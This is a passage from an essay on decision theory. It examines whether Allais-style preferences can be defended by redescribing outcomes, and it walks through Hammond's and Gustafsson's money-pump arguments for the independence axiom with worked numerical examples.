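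Redescribing the outcomes also creates a more technical problem. The axioms cover every lottery over the listed outcomes, so once "0, with disappointment" is on the list, the chooser must have preferences about lotteries that yield it with any probability, including certainty. But nobody could be disappointed at missing a million in a lottery that could only pay nothing. Savage's theorem has the same problem, because it needs an act for every way of assigning outcomes to states. The philosopher John Broome, who defends redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991), concedes that some of these acts seem causally impossible and may have no place in anyone's preferences. He replies that the expected utility formula doesn't imply that such acts exist, so it could be true even if they don't. That may be right, but without those acts Savage's proof of the formula no longer applies.

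The unrestricted list still includes plain "0", so the agent must still rank the original Gamble 2, in which the loser in the 1% cell is not disappointed. With the utilities above, its value is 0.89 + 0.10u(5), which is more than 1 whenever u(5) is above 1.1. The redescribed Allais chooser must therefore prefer this gamble to a sure million, which means being willing to risk the million as long as losing it wouldn't disappoint them. Nobody can offer them exactly that lottery, but we can still ask whether they would take it. If they wouldn't, disappointment may not be the reason for their original choice.

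### Broome's restriction and its cost

Broome limits when outcomes may count as different, so that redescription can't excuse every preference. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument, which begins with transitivity. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home, so his preferences are circular. But he explains that staying at home looks cowardly only when the alternative was mountaineering. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different outcomes, his preferences are not circular.

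If anyone may split outcomes like this, no preferences can violate transitivity or independence. Broome's principle is therefore that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers allowing any distinction, but requiring people to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference gives them no good reason to prefer one. Under either rule, Maurice's defence depends on whether avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good reason for a preference.

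This principle lets us distinguish "0, with disappointment" from "0" for Allais's chooser, because disappointment is unpleasant and it is reasonable to want to avoid it. It doesn't let us draw a similar distinction for the misreader, because the fact that the 0 came from Gamble 2 is no reason to mind it more.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists follow David Hume, who thought that preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger need not be unreasonable. On this view, people may prefer anything to anything, as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, consistency rules out nothing, but any limit makes some preferences irrational whatever else the person prefers. A defender who uses Broome's principle to protect independence therefore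 needs a notion of rationality that requires more than consistency. Allais can then ask whether it is reasonable to care about certainty for its own sake. Independence can't settle that question, because we have to answer it before we know which outcomes count as the same.

Mamou thinks Humeans can avoid this conclusion. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it cannot be used to check whether a particular description is right. That is a factual question about how Maurice sees the choice. Mamou calls for a separate theory to answer it, one that would not have to classify any preference as irrational.

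James Dreier, another philosopher who wanted to save the Humean view, proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers the mountains to home because of how that choice relates to staying at home. If Maurice never noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all. Dreier's test also involves a comparison that nobody could face in practice. Maurice should prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, even though a choice between home and the mountains can never include that option.

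Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as defensible as Maurice's, yet she has no reason to prefer "home instead of Rome" to the mountains, so she fails the test. Dreier could ask about every possible pairing, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must go through a list of imaginary choices before anyone accepts their description of a real one.

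Baccelli and Mongin nevertheless agree with Dreier in emphasizing the agent's actual preferences. A justification an outsider thinks up may have nothing to do with why the person chose as they did. They doubt, though, that asking Allais's chooser for their reasons would work. The chooser might say that they would have regretted taking Gamble 2, but anticipated regret can affect a choice in several ways, so this answer alone doesn't show that they divide the outcomes as the revised table does.

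### Turning a redescription into a theory

Baccelli and Mongin argue that participants in the debate about permissible redescriptions have overlooked how sketchy the redescriptions are. The revised Allais table, for example, includes regret at missing out on a million but not at missing out on five million, which is what happens to someone who takes Gamble 1 when the 10% slice comes up. People who feel the first regret presumably also feel the second. The table also saves the axiom only by making it inapplicable, and it makes no use of the detailed theories of regret and disappointment that economists have developed. Baccelli and Mongin propose developing the redescription with the tools of decision theory, then checking whether it still explains the choices and preserves the axiom.

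Redescription handles Sen's menu examples fairly well. For the polite guest choosing cake, Baccelli and Mongin use a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids certain options on each menu. Politeness forbids taking the largest slice on offer, so the middle slice is allowed when there are three but forbidden when only the two smaller ones are left. If we restate the menu condition to cover only permissible options, the guest no longer violates it. For the woman who changes her mind about an invitation, they use another theory of Bossert's, which treats an option as the set of outcomes it might lead to. Learning about the drugs changes that set, so the invitation becomes a different option. Both theories are complete and respectable, but they avoid a violation only because the menu condition no longer applies to these choices.

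Neumann (2007) argued in *Choosing and Describing* that Sen's inconsistencies disappear once the descriptions include every feature the chooser's rule depends on. The polite guest's options would then be "smallest", "next-to-largest" and "largest". Baccelli and Mongin count this as another case where the menu condition holds only because it never applies, but that seems wrong. On Neumann's labels, the menu {next-to-largest, largest} is part of {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}, so the condition does apply, and the guest satisfies it by taking the next-to-largest slice both times.

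Allais's choices are harder to reconcile with the axiom by redescribing the outcomes. Regret theories compare what an agent got with what they would have got from another choice in the same state of the world. One of the simplest uses the minimax-regret rule, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regrets within each pair of gambles are as follows.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
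|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 (against 2) or Gamble 3 (against 4) | 0 | u(5) − u(1) | 0 |
| Gamble 2 (against 1) or Gamble 4 (against 3) | u(1) − u(0) | 0 | 0 |

One table is enough for both pairs. In the 89% column, the options in each pair give the same prize, either a million or nothing, so neither choice can cause regret there. If the step from nothing to one million matters more than the step from one million to five million, the rule selects Gambles 1 and 3. It satisfies the sure-thing principle but can't produce Allais's choices. According to Baccelli and Mongin, more sophisticated regret theories have the same limitation if they compare results state by state. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's version produces Allais's choices, but it assumes that a separate draw decides each gamble, and it violates the sure-thing principle.

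Disappointment theories compare what an agent got with what the same gamble could have brought in other states. In a simplified version of a theory by David Bell, a prize x is worth u(x) − d(E − x), where E is the gamble's expected prize and d is a function that increases with the shortfall. The expected prize is 1.39 million in Gamble 2 and 0.50 million in Gamble 4, so winning nothing hurts more in Gamble 2. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1, u(5) = 2 and d is 0.2 times the square root of the shortfall, or zero if there is no shortfall. Gamble 1 is then worth 1 and Gamble 2 about 0.976, while Gamble 3 is worth about 0.051 and Gamble 4 about 0.073. These are Allais's choices. (This calculation averages over the possible results. Baccelli and Mongin judge each gamble by its worst result, which actually favours Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, because nothing is less of a letdown when one expected only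 0.11 million.)

The theory works because changing the prize in the 89% column changes E, which changes the value of the prizes in the other columns. That violates the sure-thing principle. Regret theories that compare results state by state satisfy the principle but can't explain Allais's choices, while disappointment theories can explain the choices but violate the principle.

A defender could answer that the principle fails only for amounts of money. If the outcome is "nothing, having expected 1.39 million", then d is part of that outcome's utility, and the agent is maximising expected utility. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalises a similar idea, in which an outcome includes what would have happened under other decisions. Allais's choices violate independence over realised outcomes, but not over these enriched ones. With a utility function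 modelled on Bell's work, the theory reproduces the choices for all but very small values of a parameter.

I think this answers the charge that redescriptions are unfinished or cut off from the rest of decision theory.

Redescribing the outcomes rescues the axiom but weakens it, as Bell's version shows. Each outcome carries a label for the expected prize, and mixing two gambles normally changes that expectation. The mixtures that independence compares would have to keep the old labels, so someone could actually face them only when all the lotteries involved have the same expected prize. For nearly every other choice about money, the enriched axiom rules out nothing.

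Baccelli and Mongin are most satisfied with the treatment of Ellsberg's urn, in which theorists separate uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about which ball comes out. An agent can obey the sure-thing principle at each level without obeying it for both together, and Ellsberg's choices then follow for suitable parameter values. But this treatment redescribes the states of the world and revises the theory, without redescribing the outcomes.

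### Savage changes his mind

After choosing Gambles 1 and 4 in Allais's problem in Paris, Savage decided that the second choice was a mistake. He did not try to excuse his choices by redescribing the outcomes. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct the reasoning that led him to this conclusion in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. If any ticket from 12 to 100 wins, both gambles in a pair have the same outcome, so he considered only tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, he thought the two pairs were "exactly parallel". In both, he had to decide whether to give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the $500,000, and so came to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He still felt drawn to his first answer, but wrote that he had "corrected an error".

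Dietrich and colleagues analyse this with a later theory of Broome's, on which reasoning can create attitudes but not remove them. Savage reasons his way to a preference for Gamble 3, and his old preference for Gamble 4 then fades without further argument. He follows a rule that seems right to him: if he prefers one option given some event, and is indifferent otherwise, he prefers it overall. He doesn't use the premise that rationality requires the sure-thing principle. This makes the account believable as psychology, but it will persuade only people who find the same rule compelling, and Allais did not.

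It is also unclear why the choice of Gamble 4 was the error, since Savage could have restored consistency by switching to Gamble 2 instead. He gives the analogy of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the same psychological mechanism operates in both cases. The difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing looks trivial, while the difference between 1% and zero looks large, just as $93.85 looks small next to the price of a car. But Savage never explains why one way of making the comparison is correct and the other mistaken. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that his example gives no support to economists who want to design policies that correct people's errors.

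Savage's reply is also incompatible with the defence from disappointment. If losing with ticket 1 feels worse after turning down a sure $500,000, the two pairs are not exactly parallel, and his argument fails at that step. So a defender of independence can't say of the same chooser in Allais's case both that they made a mistake and that the table left something out.

### If the chooser never finds out

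The dispute came up again in 2026 in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that Allais's preferences can be rational if winning nothing would be especially disappointing when there was only a 1% chance of it. But then winning nothing with that extra disappointment is a different outcome from winning nothing without it, so the preferences don't violate independence. The essay's author replied that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable, since one can always find some psychological state to explain away a violation.

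In a note added to the essay, the author distinguishes two versions of the axiom. The abstract version lets outcomes include moods, the method of randomisation and the history of the decision, so it is true by definition and can't show that anyone is being irrational. The applied version concerns tangible things such as money, consumption and lives saved, and Allais's choices violate it. The essay is directed at the applied version.

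Thornley's defence is correct for anyone whose reason really is disappointment. The author is right that choices alone can never refute it, but there is other evidence. A chooser whose only reason is disappointment has to prefer the original Gamble 2 to a sure million once the disappointment is gone. The variant in which a charity gets the money and the chooser never learns the result comes close to offering Gamble 2 without the disappointment. Disappointment can't explain the choices of the reader who said they would stick to Allais's pattern even then.

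The same reader answered differently when less was at stake. They would take the gamble in both pairs if a friend stood to win $10 or $50, or if the charity already had plenty of money. These answers are compatible with expected utility. Certainty seemed to matter to this reader only when a lot was at stake, and they suggested this was partly because it helps with planning. A plane ticket with a 10% chance of getting you to your destination isn't worth a tenth of the normal fare, since you can't arrange a trip around it.

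Planning is another reason to distinguish outcomes, one that doesn't involve feelings. A million is worth more to a charity if it can budget for the money in advance. But we can remove this reason too, by supposing that the charity hears nothing about the offer until after the draw. If someone still wants the sure million in the first pair and the gamble in the second, the only distinction left is between "nothing" and "nothing, when a million had been certain", and nobody will ever feel or use that distinction.

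On Broome's principle, that difference counts only if it could justify a preference. If it could, the chooser is rational and satisfies independence, but only because we have already decided that caring about certainty is reasonable. If it couldn't, the chooser violates independence, and the axiom's defenders need a separate argument that there is something wrong with violating it.

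## The money-pump argument for independence, step by step

Defenders of independence usually base that separate argument on choices made over time. They argue that an agent that violates the axiom will plan one thing and do another, and that a trader who knows this can profit from the change. The argument draws on a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond, which gives three principles about decision trees and shows that no agent that violates independence can satisfy all three.

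### Three principles that imply independence

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the independence axiom from how an agent behaves in decision trees. The simplest form of the derivation has three premises. The first, reduction, lets us treat a plan as a one-step lottery. Under the second, tree separability, a choice at a point in a tree depends only on what can still happen from there. The third, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to carry out, at each later choice, the plan it preferred at the start.

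Suppose an agent prefers A to B. With probability p, chance lets it choose between them, and otherwise it gets C.

```
○───p────□──── A
│        └──── B
└─1 − p── C
```

If the agent reaches the square, C can no longer happen. Tree separability then requires it to choose as if A and B had always been its only options, so it takes A. If at the start it had preferred the plan to take B, dynamic consistency would require it to take B at the square. It takes A, so it can't have preferred that plan. By reduction, the plans to take A and B are worth the same as pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C respectively. An agent that prefers A to B therefore can't prefer pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C.

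The argument so far rules out only a reversal of the preference, but the axiom also rules out indifference between the two mixtures. Hammond deals with indifference by requiring every plan that is acceptable at the start to remain acceptable later. An agent indifferent between the mixtures would violate this requirement, because it would find the plan to take B acceptable at the start but unacceptable at the square.

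Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the result for all finite trees, including those with events that have no given probabilities. The agent must have a rule of behaviour that covers every such tree and always leads to what it would have chosen from a menu of all the attainable results. Such a rule exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. Completeness follows easily because an agent in a tree has to do something, and Hammond counts it as indifferent between two options if it finds either acceptable. The "regrettable" consequences in the title come from mistakes that the agent could have recognised beforehand. They don't depend on bad luck or on the feelings that regret theories describe.

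Terminology varies across this literature. Many authors use "consequentialism" to mean tree separability, but Hammond's consequentialism of 1988 included dynamic consistency, and he called tree separability "consistency". Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, match up the terms and credit the three-premise version to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler.

Sarin and Wakker also derive the sure-thing principle without assuming reduction. In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the tree with the weather first or the crowd first, and it would be odd if this affected the vendor's decision. Suppose the vendor also evaluates trees by folding back, replacing each later gamble with a sure amount that is just as good. The vendor then has to evaluate the two warm-weather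 profits without considering the cold-weather ones when the weather comes first, and the two big-crowd profits without considering the small-crowd ones when the crowd comes first. By a theorem of W. M. Gorman's, an agent that evaluates profits in both these ways must satisfy the sure-thing principle. The proof uses no probabilities, so in place of reduction it needs only the assumption that the order of the chance events is irrelevant.

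None of this settles which premise an agent should keep. Someone who finds Allais's choices reasonable can treat the theorem as a reason to reject tree separability, for example, and see no loss in doing so. The money pump is an attempt to show that agents who violate independence can lose money as a result.

### What counts as a money pump

According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), to show that a preference is irrational, a money-pump argument must describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent with that preference ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The agent must also know in advance which decisions it will face, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not necessarily irrational.

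The original example, from 1955, concerns circular preferences. A university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. They would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. They would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, for the prestige, and for the same reason they would rather be a full professor than an associate professor. A corrupt dean offers these three swaps in turn, for $20 each. The recruit accepts them all and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. (Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example and credited it to Norman Dalkey.)

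A recruit who looked ahead would not be exploited this way. If the dean can make only these three offers, the recruit can predict that becoming an associate professor would lead them to buy back the full professorship, leaving them $60 down. They would rather be an assistant professor and $20 down, so they buy the assistant professorship and refuse the next offer. They have paid only for something they wanted. Gustafsson therefore sets this version aside and looks for decision trees that exploit even agents with foresight.

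### An agent that pays to lose an option

To see such a tree at work, we need an agent with definite preferences. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits Allais's choices by giving agents an attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, holds that people are rational if and only if they maximise risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble in this way, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds the gain in utility from each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃,

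value = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p². A coin toss between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth only 25 to this agent, because an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of one quarter.

Suppose such an agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, one million and five million. It values Allais's gambles as follows.

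| | Chance of at least 1 million | Chance of 5 million | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.0200 |

The agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Allais would. But it likes L, the lottery with a 10/11 chance of five million, much better than a sure million, because L by itself is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Squaring shrinks small probabilities far more than large ones, so a 10/11 chance keeps most of its weight while a 10% chance has a weight of 1%. The agent therefore reverses its preference between L and the million when an 89% chance of a million accompanies both.

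Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump exploits this reversal. Suppose the agent owns a sure million. A trader says that an event has an 11% chance of occurring tomorrow, and that if it occurs, the trader will offer to exchange the million for L. For a fee of 5,000 today, the trader will promise not to make the offer.

```
□──pay────── 995,000 for certain
│
└──refuse──○──11%──□──── 1 million
           │       └──── L
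           └──89%── 1 million
```

The agent works backwards from the last choice. If it refuses to pay and the event occurs, it will choose L over a million, since 1.65 is more than 1. Refusing therefore gives it an 89% chance of a million and an 11% chance of L, which is Gamble 2 and worth 0.9901. Paying leaves it with 995,000 for certain, worth 0.995 if its utility is linear up to one million. So it pays, and it would have paid any fee up to about 9,900.

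The agent could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers. Instead, it paid someone not to make an offer that it was free to turn down. This leaves it 5,000 poorer whatever happens tomorrow, even though it understood the whole arrangement from the start.

The trader has to pick the right tree. If the agent gets nothing when the 11% event doesn't occur, its best plan is to gamble, and it still wants to gamble at the square, so the trader has nothing to exploit. Another agent with Allais's preferences might prefer a sure million to L. It would stick to its plan when the common part is a million. But when the common part is nothing, it would plan to gamble and then take the million, and a trader could charge it for that.

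A naive agent with the same risk-weighted preferences picks its favourite plan without considering whether it will follow through. It refuses to pay the 5,000 because it intends to keep its million, and then takes L if the event occurs. It ends up with Gamble 2 when it could have had something it preferred, but it has paid nothing.

The trader can get money out of the naive agent by first giving it a ticket for Gamble 2. Today the trader offers to swap the ticket for a sure million, for a fee of 5,000. The agent accepts, because 0.995 is more than 0.9901. If the 11% event then occurs, the trader offers to swap the million for L, for another 5,000. The agent accepts again and now holds L, which its ticket would have given it anyway, but it has paid 10,000. If the event doesn't occur, the agent gets the million that the ticket would have paid anyway, minus 5,000. The agent with foresight would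 anticipate both swaps and keep its ticket.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson needs further assumptions, besides the tree, to conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational. Tree separability allows the agent to take L at the square whatever it planned earlier. Under backward induction, the agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given when it makes earlier ones. A continuity assumption guarantees that if the agent prefers one thing to another, it will still prefer that thing after paying a small enough fee. For the agent above, any fee below 9,900 is small enough. This assumption is different from the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

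Three other assumptions connect the loss with irrationality. The first is that a rational agent never knowingly pays for what it could have kept by turning down every offer. The second is that the situation in the tree is possible. The third is that if preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, including those in which nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

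Reduction is built into the definition of a lottery, so Gustafsson does not list it separately. The worked example depends on reduction. If the agent valued the tree in stages, it would replace L with a sure prize of utility 1.65 and value refusing to pay at 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008. That is more than 0.995, so it would keep its 5,000.

Backward induction is controversial in long trees because, to predict what it would do at a late point, an agent may have to assume that it would still be rational after making several irrational choices. Gustafsson's argument doesn't need this assumption, since paying the trader ends the series of choices. Suppose it wouldn't be irrational to refuse. The agent could then reach the square without having chosen irrationally, and would take L. But in that case refusing is worth only 0.9901, less than paying, so it is irrational after all.

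In the 2020 paper, Gustafsson argued against the same preferences with fewer assumptions and no payments. In the simple tree, chance leads either to a choice between A and B or to C. The agent prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. If it would take A on reaching the choice, it is following a plan that it likes less at the start. If it would take B, it is acting against its preference at the time of the choice. Both violate Gustafsson's principle of prospect guidance, under which an agent must not follow a plan from any point it might reach if it prefers the prospect of another plan available there.

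This argument uses few premises, but one of them, prospect guidance, takes the place of both tree separability and dynamic consistency, so anyone who rejected one of Hammond's premises will reject prospect guidance too. The money pump is a better argument because anyone can see the loss of 5,000, whatever they think about how to judge plans.

Still, the philosopher Johanna Thoma has questioned whether a defender of the argument can consistently predict the agent's choices by one standard and condemn the result by another. If rationality means pursuing what one prefers at each moment, the agent is right to take L at the square. If it means doing well by the preferences one had at the start, a rational agent would have kept its million. Gustafsson accepts both standards and points out that they never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility. If a violator of independence can't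 meet both, that is what the argument was meant to prove. This is a good reply to someone who already accepts both standards, but an agent that finds them in conflict could equally conclude that one of them isn't a requirement of rationality.

### From Allais's choices to the full axiom

The Independence Money Pump works only on an agent who has a preference between L and a sure million. Someone with Allais's preferences might be indifferent between them, or have no view. For this case, Gustafsson gives another decision tree, adapted from Howard Raiffa, that uses only the two preferences Allais asked about.

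The trader tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets Gamble 2, and the trader charges 5,000 to swap it for Gamble 1. If it lands tails, the agent gets Gamble 3, and the trader charges 5,000 to swap it for Gamble 4. Buchak's agent accepts either way. After heads, it values swapping at 0.995 and keeping Gamble 2 at 0.9901. After tails, it values swapping at about 0.015 (if utility is also linear just below zero) and keeping Gamble 3 at 0.0121.

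Before the toss, refusing both swaps gives an even chance of Gamble 2 or Gamble 3, and accepting both gives an even chance of Gamble 1 or Gamble 4. Both plans come to a 5% chance of five million, a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of nothing, so the agent is going to pay 5,000 for the odds it already has.

Knowing this, it will pay 2,000 before the toss if the trader promises to make no further offers. It then has the gamble it started with and is 2,000 poorer in every case. The only new assumption is the dominance principle that a gamble gets worse if each of its outcomes gets worse and the probabilities stay the same. Buchak accepts a stronger principle than this, so a defender of risk-weighted utility can't avoid the argument by denying it. According to Gustafsson, the same tree can be used to money-pump an agent with Ellsberg's preferences.

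But excluding reversals isn't enough to establish expected utility theory. Gustafsson shows this in the 2020 paper with a deliberately implausible theory that has good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. A lottery's value is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but if we mix each of them half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero, so the preference becomes indifference without reversing. This theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity and never produces a reversal, yet it isn't a version of expected utility.

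Excluding cases like this takes a longer argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures of each with C. Let A⁻ be a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. By a dominance principle, the mixture containing A⁻ is worse than the mixture containing A. By transitivity, it is also worse than the mixture containing B. The agent's preference between A⁻ and B is therefore reversed when each is mixed with C, so the Independence Money Pump applies. If the agent can't compare the original mixtures, only completeness rules out its preferences. The table lists the assumptions each result requires beyond those of the Independence Money Pump.

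| What the argument excludes | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|
| Preferring A to B, but preferring the mixture with B to the mixture with A | None |
| Preferring the mixture with A for one common part and the mixture with B for another, as in Allais's choices | A weak dominance principle |
| Preferring A to B without preferring the mixture with A to the mixture with B | Completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle |

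Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs the result in the bottom row. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that sequential dominance arguments could establish completeness, but his 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for it and another for transitivity. Whether a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences is a separate dispute. Anyone who thinks it can is able to reject completeness and so resist the argument for the full axiom, but would still have to answer the argument against Allais's choices.

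### Memory and foresight

The agent that pays 5,000 to avoid an offer does so because it looks ahead and expects that it would otherwise give up its million tomorrow. It is therefore a counterexample to the common complaint that money pumps catch only agents with no foresight or no memory. The complaint does hold for the dean's recruit, and the naive agent could have saved itself by looking ahead.

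At the square, the agent would still remember the 89% chance that didn't come up and its plan to keep the million. Under tree separability, these memories give it no reason to choose either way. The complaint about memory is therefore best understood as an objection to tree separability. An agent that took the past into account could stick to its plan, as advocates of resolute choice recommend.

Arkes and colleagues found in 2016 that people do not let a trader pump them continuously. Gustafsson isn't troubled by this, because the argument is about whether the preferences are rational, not whether a trader could get rich from them. If people escape by changing their preferences, they give up the preferences that the argument is meant to show are irrational.

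Some people with Allais's preferences would not need to change anything. One example is a chooser who takes the sure million only because losing it would be bitterly disappointing. In the trader's tree, a sure million is also available at the square, so losing with L would disappoint them there too. If the disappointment is large enough to explain their choice of Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, it is also large enough to make them turn down L at the square, and the reverse holds too. They therefore keep the million, as they planned, and the trader earns nothing.

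The pump therefore applies to choosers who value certainty for its own sake, whose preferences redescription did not explain. They might object that "L, after giving up a guaranteed million" is a different outcome from plain L. In reply, Gustafsson combines a principle much like Broome's with an argument that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about options one no longer has. That may be right, but it is a claim about what is worth caring about, and the money pump was supposed to work without such a claim.

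### What the loss proves

It is hard to say where the pumped agent makes a mistake. At the square, it would prefer L, so at the start it can't rely on itself to keep the million. Its real options are therefore 995,000 for certain and Gamble 2, and it takes the one it prefers. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given the agent's preferences. The argument is a criticism of those preferences, because they prevent the agent from getting the million without paying.

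The philosopher Brian Hedden compares such cases to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rational players each pursue their own ends and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't usually conclude that either player is irrational, which suggests that we shouldn't conclude it about an agent whose earlier and later selves fail to cooperate. Gustafsson answers that the two prisoners want different things, while the agent's preferences stay the same. They do stay the same in the sense that the agent's ranking of lotteries never changes. But at the start the agent wants to keep the million if it reaches the square, and once it gets there it wants L. Its earlier and later selves therefore disagree about that choice, just as the prisoners do.

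The agent also has no obvious reason to switch to expected utility. If it kept its utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and stopped weighting for risk, Gamble 2 would be worth 1.09, so it would accept L at the square and end up with Gamble 2, which it now considers worse than paying the trader and having 995,000. If it instead lowered its utility for five million to 1.05, it would keep its million without paying, but in Allais's other problem it would have to choose Gamble 3, which it now considers worse than Gamble 4. Unless it became exactly indifferent between L and a million, it would have to give up something it currently values to conform to the axiom.

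The argument is weak as practical advice. The most this agent can lose in the trader's tree is 9,900 out of a million, and few people will ever meet such a trader, though the same agent may also turn down free information, which is a more ordinary situation. Gustafsson explicitly doesn't offer the argument as advice. He regards the likelihood of meeting an exploiter as irrelevant because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. In his view, preferences that would force someone to do something irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

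That principle is attractive but needs limits, because expected utility maximisers can also give up sure gains. Imagine a trader who makes an infinite series of offers, each adding to the agent's winnings, but who takes everything back and charges a fee if the agent accepts them all. Whenever the agent stops, it gives up a sure gain it could have had by accepting one more offer. If giving up a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, wanting more money would be irrational. Gustafsson responds that only exploitation, meaning paying for what one could have kept, is a sign of irrationality, and that an agent with foresight can avoid it even in infinite decision trees.

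It is unclear whether the argument can rely on this distinction. Suppose Buchak's agent owns nothing, and a benefactor offers it a choice between 995,000 now and a tree that gives it a million with probability 0.89 and otherwise a choice between a million and L. It takes the 995,000, giving up a sure 5,000. It is exactly as well off as it was after dealing with the trader, but nobody has exploited it. If its preferences were defective in the trader's tree, they are surely just as defective here. A defender would do better to condemn giving up sure gains only in finite trees, much as Gustafsson in 2020 proposed restricting the principles to choices with finitely many alternatives.

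With that restriction, the charge against the agent is that it knew it could have a million for certain in a finite tree and still ended up with less. Buchak accepts that risk-weighted preferences have drawbacks but maintains that agents who have them can be rational over time, whether they predict their later choices or stick to their plans. Rachael Briggs disputes this for agents that predict their choices. Judging by the trader's tree alone, the agent's preferences are better described as costly than as irrational. Calling them irrational is justified only if the agent was right to expect that, on reaching the square, it would have no good reason to keep the million as it had planned.

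## Ways to violate independence without being pumped

The agent paid the trader 5,000 because it predicted that it would take L at the square and treated that prediction as fixed. Its preferences over lotteries didn't commit it to this way of choosing. It could also have ignored the later choice, or decided to keep the million and then kept it. Economists first compared these procedures for people whose tastes change over time. Robert Strotz asked in 1956 what consumers should do if they can foresee abandoning their spending plans. Edward McClennen later extended the comparison to people who violate independence, and argued in 1990 that they can avoid being pumped by keeping to their plans.

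### Three procedures in one tree

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, follows an agent called Frieda through a version of Allais's problem. Frieda prefers a sure million to L, but she also prefers Gamble 4, a 10% chance of five million, to Gamble 3, an 11% chance of one million. Suppose she owns a ticket for Gamble 4. With probability 0.89 the ticket turns out to be worthless. Otherwise it becomes L, and a trader will then offer her a million in exchange. For a fee of 100 today, the trader will promise not to make the offer. (Thoma's Frieda pays to bind herself in advance, which comes to the same thing.)

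```
□──pay 100── Gamble 4, minus 100
│
└──refuse──○──11%──□──swap── 1 million
           │       └──keep── L
           └──89%── nothing
```

If Frieda plans to swap, she gets Gamble 3. If she plans to keep L, she gets Gamble 4, which she prefers. So at the start she wants to keep L, but if she reaches the second square she will want to swap it for the million. What she does depends on her decision procedure.

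| Procedure | First square | Second square | Result | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuse | Swap | Gamble 3 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Pay 100 | Not reached | Gamble 4, minus 100 | Reduction |
| Resolute | Refuse | Keep L | Gamble 4 | Tree separability |

A naive Frieda intends to keep L but swaps it anyway, so she ends up taking a gamble she liked less. Gustafsson distinguishes this from myopic choice, in which an agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. The recruit who paid the corrupt dean three times was myopic.

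A sophisticated Frieda reasons backward from the second square. She predicts that she would swap there, so she expects to end up with Gamble 3 if she refuses to pay the fee. She prefers Gamble 4 minus 100 to Gamble 3, so she pays. A resolute Frieda also predicts that she will want to swap, but she decides to keep L anyway, and does.

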